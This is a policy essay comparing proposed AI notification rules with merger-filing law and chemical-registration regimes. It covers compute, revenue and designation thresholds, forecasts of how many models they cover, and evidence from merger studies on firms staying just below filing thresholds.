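| | HSR Act | TSCA section 5 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A deal above $133.9 million | Any new chemical that isn't exempt | One tonne a year per company |
| What the company files | Business information and documents | Data it already has | Set data that grow with tonnage |
| Who must make the case | The government, in court | EPA, in a written finding | The company supplies data; authorities must justify a restriction |
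| If the agency does nothing | The deal may close after 30 days | Manufacture stays forbidden | The company may start after three weeks |
| Is approval given? | No, only not withheld | Yes, often with conditions | No, only acceptance of a complete dossier |

The two chemicals laws show that a demanding filing and a demanding approval process don't have to go together. REACH requires companies to produce a lot of evidence, then lets them proceed unless the agency objects. TSCA requires a government decision on every chemical but lets companies file with very little evidence. An AI law could follow REACH by requiring a fixed set of test results while leaving the release decision to the developer. This is probably the better model if lawmakers are more worried about licensing than about paperwork.

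TSCA requires EPA to decide on new chemicals even when it has little data, and caution then leads it to restrict them. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified for an industry coalition in March 2026, complained that EPA finds that the vast majority of new chemicals may present an unreasonable risk. *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, by Bergeson & Campbell, the law firm where Engler works, summarizes the testimony as blaming ambiguous terms in the 2016 law, including "may present unreasonable risk". He did not blame missing data. If he is right, a clearer legal test would speed up reviews more than better filings would. This matters for AI too, because "unreasonable risk" is no easier to define for a model than for a chemical.

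### The argument over silence returns

According to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), the House released draft changes to TSCA on January 15, 2026, and the Senate released its own on February 26, but neither draft had been formally introduced by late March.

The Senate draft would sort chemicals into faster and slower reviews and let EPA-accredited outside assessors help with them. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, worried that it would allow chemicals to be approved before an understaffed EPA had finished analysing them. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, compared that outcome to the 1976 law. Bergeson & Campbell, however, read the draft as requiring EPA's decision before a chemical could reach the market, except through one special "stewardship pathway".

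The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) also wouldn't treat EPA's silence as approval. If EPA missed a deadline, it would have to explain why in writing. But the draft would weaken the review by requiring EPA to show that an unreasonable risk was "more likely than not" to occur, and by letting it exempt chemicals that a regulator in another OECD country had approved for the same use.

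Congress postponed the amendments as the midterm elections approached and extended EPA's authority to charge TSCA fees only until December 11, 2026, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers, according to *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026). A return to approval by silence now looks unlikely, since Republicans wrote both drafts and Democrats criticised many of the Senate draft's provisions.

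Since September 2025, EPA has let manufacturers request priority review for chemicals that support large data center projects, such as those with at least $500 million in committed spending. This change indirectly helps AI companies.

The European Commission planned to propose a revision of REACH by the end of 2025. Its internal scrutiny board rejected the supporting impact assessment that September, and the Commission missed the date. The Commission had discussed making registrations expire after ten years, which would turn a one-time filing into a recurring one.

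### How far the comparison with AI goes

A developer preparing a release, like two companies preparing a merger, knows far more about it than the government does and chooses when it happens. The FTC tries to act before firms integrate because acting later may be too late to prevent the harm, and the same reasoning applies to open-weight models.

Manufacture, not sale, triggers TSCA's filing requirement, so a company that makes a new chemical and uses it only in its own plant may still have to file. Most AI laws lack an equivalent rule, which would cover internal deployment that reports tied to public release miss. Lawmakers shouldn't copy TSCA's research exemption without changes, however. The exemption covers small laboratory quantities of a chemical, but a frontier developer's own research may be the most sensitive use of its model.

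The comparison is weaker for updates, because developers change their models often, while a merger closes once and a chemical keeps its structure. After a company completes TSCA review and starts production, EPA adds the chemical to the inventory, and other companies can generally make it without filing again. If a company updated its model every month and each version needed a 90-day review, about three versions would be under review at any time.

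Chemicals law partly addresses changes after an initial filing. EPA can designate a "significant new use" of a chemical, and anyone who wants to begin that use must then file a notice and wait for a finding, as for a new substance. REACH requires companies to update their dossiers when they change how much they make, add uses or learn of new hazards. A similar rule for AI might treat connecting a model to laboratory equipment as a significant new use. But EPA has to identify each use by rule in advance, which would be difficult for a regulator to do with a general-purpose model whose users keep finding new uses.

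Hidden dangers are a more serious problem. A chemical's long-term effects may also be unknown when a company files, but toxicologists have standard tests for many of them. Unlike a molecule's toxicity, a model's capabilities can increase after release if users find better prompts, give it new tools or train it further. A filing can report the developer's test results, but it can't set a reliable upper limit on what the model will be able to do. Compute is also a worse basis than tonnage for deciding how much evidence to demand, because larger volumes of a chemical usually mean more exposure, while the link between compute and danger is looser.

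A court can break up a completed merger, though often badly, and a regulator can stop production of a chemical, though what has already escaped stays in the soil. Publishing a model's weights is harder to undo than either, while releasing a model that runs only on the developer's servers is easier to undo. A mandatory waiting period therefore makes much more sense for open-weight releases than for hosted ones, although withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo a cyberattack already carried out with it.

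Finally, the HSR Act depends on the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The HSR filing gives the government time to enforce that prohibition. New York's original RAISE bill contained the closest AI equivalent, a ban on unreasonably risky releases, but the final law omits it. If a state added a 30-day notice to its current AI law, officials would have a month to prepare a case but would probably lack a clear prohibition to base it on.

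## Choosing which models and developers must notify

Merger law covers deals above a certain value, and REACH covers chemicals above a certain tonnage, but AI has no equally obvious unit. Lawmakers have used or proposed four measures: the compute used to train a model, the model's results on tests, the developer's revenue or spending, and an agency's decision to name a particular model. A good measure would track danger closely, be available before training ends and be checkable by outsiders, but none of the four meets all three criteria.

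These are the main lines in force or proposed:

| Rule | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation | No size test |
| California's SB 53, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations | No size test |
| SB 53, large developers | The same | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), all frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations | No size test |
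| FRONTIER Act, large developers | The same | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |

### Training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the main practical reason for using compute. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

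A common rule of thumb is C = 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number of active parameters.

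Suppose a developer trains a model with 4×10^11 active parameters on 4×10^13 tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 9.6×10^25 operations, which is 4% short of California's threshold. The model crosses the EU's threshold about a tenth of the way through training, after roughly 4.2 trillion tokens. Since the developer chose the parameter and token counts in advance, it could have notified the European Commission on the first day of training.

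A regulator with access to the developer's records can also check the figure from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, often has to estimate compute from benchmark scores because the developer has published no details. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put the estimate for the model above anywhere from about 4×10^25 to 2×10^26, so an outsider couldn't tell whether California's law applied. EU notices must explain how the developer reached its estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, which gives officials an explanation they can check.

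Training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research finding shows models above 10^26 operations to be particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same threshold, and most of its supporters defended it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Heim and Koessler treat compute as an initial filter that picks out models worth a closer look, an approach that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites with approval. Such a filter would be a poor basis for a ban, but it is good enough for a notification requirement, because the filing begins the closer look.

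### Counting rules and hard cases

If the developer in the example spends another 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, the total rises to 1.06×10^26. California's law would then apply, because it counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. The U.S. House of Representatives bill uses nearly the same wording. If either text counted only the original run, it would not cover this model.

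Ball and Ramakrishnan list several other open questions about counting compute. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? Repeating 5% of the original run would push the example over 10^26 even without reinforcement learning. Does compute count if the developer used it to generate artificial training data, or to try a technique that didn't work? If a model keeps learning after release, does its total keep growing? Two states with identical thresholds could answer differently, so that only one state's law covers a given model. Small differences in method also matter most to a developer just below the threshold, which has a reason to choose the method that keeps it there. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that all these questions can be answered. The Commission's guidelines include an annex on how to estimate compute, but California's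 law has no equivalent.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is a harder case because the small model ends up much more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Training a model with 4×10^10 active parameters on 2×10^13 tokens takes only 4.8×10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold, even if the model it imitates took 5×10^26. Under the EU guidelines, the larger model's compute counts when deciding whether the smaller one is a general-purpose model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Act's systemic-risk test refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which suggests that the larger model's compute counts there too.

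The American wording is less clear. It includes compute from the original training run and any later changes to "a preceding foundation model", but a developer could argue that a distilled model is a new model with its own original run. Even a clear rule would be hard to apply to a company that distils a rival's model from its public answers, because that company doesn't know how much compute the rival used.

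A threshold on training compute also misses capabilities that come from using more computation when a model runs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before it answers, and models of this kind do better on many tasks when they have more time. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and within months o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. Epoch AI thinks these mini models probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, which would put them below even the EU's threshold. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel on one problem.

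Counting the computation used to run a model toward the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the total would depend on customers' use and nobody would know it before release. It would be better to require developers to test a model at the largest computing budget they plan to offer and report the result. But that only helps if the law already covers the developer for another reason.

Even a flagship model might fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 operations. If both estimates are right, GPT-5's pretraining fell short of 10^26, and the model could have passed the threshold only if reinforcement learning or other later stages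 added enough compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take such models as evidence that compute thresholds are failing, but their definition of "training compute" includes only what a developer uses before reinforcement learning. Their criticism applies less to laws that count reinforcement learning. In mid-2025, observers thought the later stages of training took 10% to 20% of a model's training budget and expected that share to grow, so the compute counted under these laws should grow too.

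The compute thresholds apply only to general-purpose models. Under the EU guidelines, a model that can only play chess doesn't count as general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. A specialised model for designing viruses might be exempt for the same reason. Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none, so for now a threshold at that level would miss them even if the laws covered specialised models.

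### Tested capability

Testing measures capability, which is what regulators care about. The EU's systemic-risk category formally depends on capability too. The European Commission's *Article 51* page defines a systemic-risk model by its "high impact capabilities", and the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In principle, then, a developer whose model reaches that level with 8×10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, has to notify the Commission without waiting to be designated. In practice, few developers below the threshold are likely to volunteer that their model qualifies.

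The main weakness is timing, because tests of an unfinished model can't show what the finished one will do. Dangerous tendencies may also emerge during training, when Ball and Ramakrishnan think they are hardest to measure.

Once a model is released, outsiders can test it themselves. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a capability index, on which GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. But a precise threshold on such an index would be arbitrary. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with an uncertainty range of about 159 to 165, which includes Fable 5's score. A threshold of 162 would cover Fable 5 and exempt GPT-5.5 Pro, even though the difference between them may be noise. A general index is also a poor measure of any specific danger, so a test of one skill, such as the classified cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409, can be more useful.

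Developers also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one triggers the duty to file, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue. A law can avoid this by requiring every developer above some simpler threshold to test for them. Test results are therefore better for deciding how much a developer must file than whether it must file at all.

### Revenue and spending

A company knows its revenue and spending long before it finishes training a model, and accountants already check both. Outsiders see less of a private company's accounts, but they can estimate its resources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. A lab with a million H100s could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. Such estimates can show which companies are able to train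 a frontier model, but not which models they are training.

Lawmakers use revenue mainly to exempt small companies. It is a poor guide to danger because it measures sales. Spending is a better guide because it pays for the compute and research that make models more capable, but a company with one dangerous model may spend as much as a company with ten harmless ones.

The FRONTIER Act's large tier has both a revenue and a spending requirement. A lab that has spent $3 billion on AI development over three years but has almost no revenue would fall outside the tier, even though it has spent three times the minimum. California's revenue test would also exclude it from the heavier duties there.

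If the lab has trained a model above 10^26 operations, the federal bill would still require it to report serious incidents and publish a transparency report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft set a revenue minimum for all frontier developers, which the introduced bill dropped for the lowest tier. But the transparency report covers only risk assessments done under a developer's safety framework, and the bill requires only large developers to have a framework. The lab could probably comply by publishing little more than the model's languages, uses and release date.

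The lab also wouldn't have to register or send summaries of the risks from internal use. Yet a company with no products uses its models only internally, so the summaries should cover companies like it first. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue condition, which adds very little protection for small start-ups because a $1 billion spending minimum already excludes them.

### Designation by an agency

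An agency can also decide case by case, as the European Commission can for models below its threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* limits this power to models whose capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, test results and user numbers among the criteria.

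Designating models individually could in theory identify dangerous models better than any single numerical threshold, and it is the most obvious way to cover distilled models and small models that reason for a long time. But the agency has to learn that a model exists and gather evidence about it, which will usually happen after release. Developers also can't easily predict whether a model will be designated. In the EU, they can ask the European Commission to reassess a designation, but they must wait at least six months and give new reasons.

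The EU designates models one at a time, so a designated model's successor needs a new decision if it also stays under the threshold. If the agency could designate the developer instead, officials would still be surprised by the first model but not by the second. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no power to designate models or developers below the Act's thresholds.

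### Covering developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would abandon model thresholds almost entirely. Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with financial regulation because they think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight.

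Part of their case is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful new algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own a highly autonomous model that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. A rule that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations could miss all of these dangers.

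They also argue that there is no clear line between one model and the next, because developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. If every small change counted as a new model, developers would have to file an absurd amount of paperwork, but a looser definition may miss the change that matters. They propose that a company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and report in between if it makes a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

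This is a strong argument about whom to regulate, but it is weaker as a design for notification. A duty to give advance notice has to define the event that triggers it. If the trigger is "a substantial capability gain", the developer must judge whether it has to file, and a developer in a hurry will tend to decide that it doesn't. The spending test also has to define which spending it covers. The sample law covers research aimed at "reasoning capabilities comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is harder to apply than a count of operations. The FRONTIER Act's definition, which lists training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation among the costs, is easier to audit.

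Another reply is that dangerous models may not stay expensive. If companies well behind the frontier can build a model that helps make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold will not cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for such models, though they think the leading developers would still need rules of their own. They are more confident that the law can handle companies that split up to stay under the threshold, because courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together.

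The two approaches can be combined. In one version, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call a sensible intermediate step, a company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations takes on duties that cover all its risky activities. American law already does this in part, since its size tiers apply to companies and some duties cover everything a company does with its frontier models. But it requires a transparency report only for models above 10^26 operations, so a large developer could release a model like o3-mini without one.

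Notification rules would work better if they used compute or spending to identify developers, then required those developers to give notice of every significant release, regardless of the compute used. This would cover distilled models and small reasoning models from the leading companies, and give developers less reason to argue over a few percent of compute. It would still miss a newcomer with a cheap but dangerous model, which is the best reason to also keep a power of designation.

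### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models covered. They project the total computing power available for AI, estimate the share that goes into training released models, and divide that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows are running totals, and the last includes only models released in that year.

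| Models covered | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be. Epoch AI's range for 2027 runs from about 10 models if investment is weak to about 80 if it is strong.

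The available counts are too old to show whether the forecasts for 2026 are right. When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. A later list from Epoch AI has 33 models above 10^25, plus 22 that Epoch AI thinks are below that threshold but can't rule out. The list's newest entries date from mid-2025.

These numbers aren't forecasts of how many notices a government would receive. They leave out models that companies never announce, which matter for internal deployment, and Epoch AI counts a base model and its later variants as one. But they also include models that nobody offers in Europe or the United States.

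### Changing the thresholds

The compute used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of four to five a year, so in eighteen months the largest models will use about ten times as much compute as a threshold set at today's frontier. A threshold tied to the largest existing model would avoid this problem. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one, and update the threshold every three months. That would keep the number of covered models at about 15 a year.

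A moving threshold has two drawbacks. Developers don't know how much compute their rivals have used, so the regulator would have to find out and publish a number. More importantly, a model doesn't become safer because someone else has trained a bigger one. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will still be able to when the largest model is trained with 10^28. A moving threshold makes sense if the aim is to learn what is new at the frontier, but finding every model above some level of danger is easier with a fixed one.

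The European Commission must amend the EU's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can raise or lower them. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider an increase at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. One argument for allowing only increases is that it assures smaller developers that officials can't gradually extend the law to them. Another is that the forecasts suggest covering too many models is a likelier problem than covering too few.

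But the restriction conflicts with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If companies learned to build a dangerous model with 3×10^25 operations, the Under Secretary couldn't extend the law to it without a new act of Congress. The bill's preemption clause might also stop states from regulating that model themselves.

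## How firms behave near a filing threshold

Wherever lawmakers set a threshold, a lot of activity will fall below it. Most of that activity is harmless and would have happened anyway, which is why the threshold exists. Some of it happens only because companies don't have to report it, which is a reason to lower the threshold or find another way to learn about small cases. The rest belongs above the threshold, but companies have deliberately restructured it to fall below. That calls for a rule based on the substance of a transaction or training run rather than its form.

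The best evidence on how firms behave near a filing threshold comes from merger law, because the threshold has changed and economists can compare thousands of deals above and below it.

### When Congress stopped requiring reports

In 2001 the main HSR threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019) used the change as a natural experiment in *Stealth Consolidation*. He compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, since a change in the economy should have affected both groups. Within each group, he compared mergers between companies in the same industry with all other mergers.

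Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply among these deals but not among larger ones. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) estimates the increase at 324 same-industry mergers a year, and the result hardly changed when he left out software companies or deals above $150 million.

This is strong evidence that companies behave differently when they are unwatched, but it doesn't show that the extra mergers did any harm, and Wollmann had conceded that the data couldn't settle that question. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, makes the same point and objects that the industry codes in the study are far broader than real markets, so many of the "competitors" may not have competed. Lower filing costs could also have encouraged harmless mergers,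 but this explanation is less convincing because they should have encouraged mergers between unrelated companies too.

*How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis clinics, does measure harm. It covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only about half of them. When a reported purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC forced the buyer to sell clinics in up to about 90% of cases. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even when they created a local monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%, and the share hospitalized rose by 4 points from 64%.

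Wollmann estimates that requiring reports of every dialysis merger would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. To model these totals, Wollmann assumed the FTC would have policed the exempt deals as it policed the reported ones, and left out the companies' own compliance costs. Even a tenth of the estimated benefits would far exceed the government's costs.

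Two studies of other health markets had different results. In *Mergers that Matter* (2023), Feng, Hwang and colleagues looked at purchases of prescription drugs by companies that already sold a drug for the same kind of illness. Prices rose by an average of 60% after deals below the threshold and 12% after deals above it, though they couldn't distinguish the 12% rise from zero. They didn't know which companies had filed, so they used deal size as a rough guide.

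Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum (2023), in *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement*, used the antitrust agencies' own records to identify which of 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016 had been reported. They found that prices rose by about 5% on average, with no sign of larger increases after unreported mergers. One possible reason is that insurers, who pay the hospitals' bills, told the agencies about mergers that threatened competition, whether or not the hospitals had filed.

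If that explanation is right, a notification requirement adds most where nobody else is likely to complain. Hospital mergers are public and cost insurers money, so insurers have a reason to complain. When a company uses a frontier model only in-house, there is no one like the insurer to complain, apart from the occasional whistleblower, so AI may be more like dialysis mergers than hospital mergers.

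### Deals just under the line

Reshaping should cause bunching, in which an unusual number of cases sit just below the threshold. Wollmann didn't test for bunching in his 2019 study because the law forbids companies to manipulate a deal's value to avoid filing, and because people's preference for round prices made $50 million awkward to study. He counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million, compared with 5 to 10 in each of the nearby $100,000 bands he checked.

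The threshold later began to change every year and stopped being a round number, which made it much easier to test whether firms were responding to it. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart studied American deals from 2001 to 2019 and described their results in a 2021 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*. They found that deals bunched just below the threshold and that the bunching moved with it each year. They found no bunching in the hotel and real estate industries, where deals are always exempt, or around the following year's threshold. According to the abstract of the full study, which has the same title, the excess just below the threshold was about 40%.

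Judging by the contracts, buyers kept deals below the line by paying a lower headline price and making up for it with benefits such as jobs for the target's managers, better insurance for its directors, and earnouts (later payments that depend on how the business performs). These deals were more common between companies in the same industry, and consumer prices rose after some of them. The study can't identify which deals were manipulated, and the 40% applies only to mergers in a narrow band below the line.

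In the drug industry, the companies with the most to hide seem to do most of the bunching. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) examined whether drug companies buy rivals' unfinished drugs in order to shut them down. It found that deals bunched below the HSR threshold only when the buyer already had a competing drug or project. It also compared what happened to the drugs in deals up to 5% below the threshold with those in deals up to 5% above it, then repeated the comparison around an invented threshold with no legal effect.

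| Outcome by June 2017 | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinued, real threshold | 94.6% | 83.3% |
| Launched, real threshold | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Discontinued, invented threshold | 88.9% | 93.0% |
| Launched, invented threshold | 3.7% | 4.4% |

The gaps are statistically significant at the real threshold but not at the invented one, so the small difference in price can't easily explain them. "Killer Acquisitions" estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were meant to kill the drug. It doesn't conclude that society is worse off overall, because the hope of being bought may encourage people to start drug companies.

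A 2021 FTC study found that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made 616 unreported acquisitions worth at least $1 million between 2010 and 2019. Of these, 94 were above the size threshold for reporting, although other exemptions may have applied. Counting deferred or contingent pay to founders and key employees would have put nine more above the threshold, and counting debts would have added three.

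That makes at most 12 of the 522 deals below the threshold, or about 2%. Wollmann says in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that the study shows many of the deals would have been reportable under a broader definition of price, but the FTC's figures don't support "many". Most of the deals were simply small, with 65% worth $25 million or less. The FTC didn't measure the deals' effects on competition, so its figures can't show how many were harmless. It also left out deals that consisted mainly of hiring people, which have since become the main subject of dispute.

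Companies that fall below a filing threshold can do harm even if they did nothing to stay below it. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2024) studied only mergers with publicly listed targets, whose share prices make a deal's value hard to manipulate. They found no bunching of deals just below the threshold, but companies cut research spending and patenting more after unreported mergers than after reported ones of similar size.

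The damage was concentrated in mergers that came before the buyer's first reported deal. Once a company had been through a review, even its unreported mergers did less harm, perhaps because it expected the agencies to keep watching. Companies also change in other ways as they grow, so the order of events doesn't prove that review caused the difference. Still, the pattern gives some support to using a threshold to identify developers and then tracking all their significant releases.

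### Keeping quiet

A threshold can also make companies below it more secretive. Wollmann found that about 60% of the more than 123,000 deals completed between 1994 and 2011 had no published price. After the 2001 change, deals with undisclosed prices grew nearly 50% more than deals with disclosed ones. Barrios and Wollmann (2022) found in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* that giving information to investors exposes a company to antitrust risk because the agencies read the same announcements.

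Compute thresholds may similarly discourage AI developers from disclosing how much compute they use. A company whose model falls just under 10^26 training operations has a new reason not to publish figures that would let outsiders check the total. Most large developers had stopped publishing their training compute before these laws existed, so the thresholds can't have started the practice, but they do nothing to reverse it.

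### Thinner evidence from chemicals

There seem to be no studies of chemical companies comparable to the merger studies, though the incentives to stay below a threshold are clear. REACH counts tonnage separately for each legal entity, so a corporate group could divide production between subsidiaries and keep each in a lower band with fewer tests. A company that makes 99 tonnes of a substance also has a good reason not to make 100. But the European Chemicals Agency publishes tonnages only in broad bands, so outsiders can't see whether companies cluster just below 100 tonnes.

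Companies can also claim that a substance is an intermediate, meaning that they use it up in making something else. REACH requires much less data on intermediates handled under strictly controlled conditions. The agency has questioned some of these claims, which shows that they need checking, but not how often companies misuse the category or how many would have made less of a substance if they couldn't.

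TSCA's low-volume exemption is a different sort of threshold because a company has to apply for it, and EPA has 30 days to review the application. EPA therefore still knows about companies that hold production down to qualify. They get a shorter review in exchange for a limit on quantity, which may be reasonable if the danger really does depend on how much they make.

### How an AI developer could stay below a threshold

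In the merger cases, buyers who avoided filing usually did so by paying roughly what they would have paid anyway and calling part of it something else. An AI developer is likewise more likely to relabel its compute or revenue than to build a worse model, because compute makes its product competitive. All of the following would probably be lawful under at least some current rules.

How a developer accounts for its sales can affect whether it crosses a revenue threshold. Suppose it sells $800 million of access to its models through a cloud company that keeps 40%. Depending on the contract, accounting rules may have the developer record the full $800 million or only its own $480 million, and only the first figure is above California's $500 million threshold for large developers. The state could argue that "gross revenues" means the larger figure. The rules for counting compute are also unsettled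 and leave similar room for interpretation.

California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, but affiliation depends on control. If a large company supplied most of a lab's money and chips without controlling it, only the lab's own revenue would count. Merger law has a similar gap. *Private Equity Stealth Rollups in Anesthesiology*, by Wollmann, Ramos and colleagues, states that buyers backed by private equity firms face less strict reporting requirements than buyers backed by public companies, because of how the investments are structured.

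A developer whose pretraining has used 9.6×10^25 operations could limit reinforcement learning to 3×10^24 and finish at 9.9×10^25, just under the American threshold, then recover some of the lost performance by letting the model reason for longer. It could instead train three specialist models at 6×10^25 each and add a small program that sends each question to the right one. Training would total 1.8×10^26 operations, but no single model would cross the threshold. The developer could also keep its largest model in-house and sell a smaller one distilled from it, in which case it might never owe a transparency report in the United States.

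There is no well-documented case of a developer doing any of this to avoid an AI law. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI must have had reasons other than avoiding an American reporting rule. No such rule with a threshold of 10^26 was in force when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, because President Trump had revoked the federal reporting order and California had not yet enacted SB 53. Motives will be just as ambiguous in future cases, because a smaller training run also saves money and time.

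Economists won't be able to determine whether developers limit training compute to avoid filing by using a bunching test, which looks for an unusual number of cases just below a threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart could study mergers this way because they had two decades of deals with known prices. There are only a few dozen frontier AI models, and outside estimates of their compute are typically wrong by a factor of two. If three developers stopped training at 9.5×10^25 operations, just below a 10^26 threshold, only someone with access to their records would notice.

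AI developers currently have little reason to avoid crossing a filing threshold. A developer that crosses California's compute threshold has to publish a report much like the one it already publishes, whereas a company that crosses the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) merger threshold pays a fee, waits a month and may lose the deal. Developers would have more reason to stay below the threshold if lawmakers added a waiting period or a power to block releases, so lawmakers need to write the rules for counting compute more carefully as the requirements become stricter.

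### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

AI companies are already in a dispute over whether they have avoided a merger notification requirement. In a "reverse acquihire", a large company hires a start-up's leaders and many of its staff and licenses its technology, while the start-up continues to exist on paper. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, the US merger notification law, covers purchases of shares and assets but generally doesn't cover hiring people or taking a non-exclusive licence.

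Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection AI's models, plus $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the staff Microsoft hired, according to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Amazon hired Adept's founders and about 66% of its employees. In late 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from the AI chip start-up Groq and hired its chief executive. The two companies apparently didn't file a premerger notification, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026).

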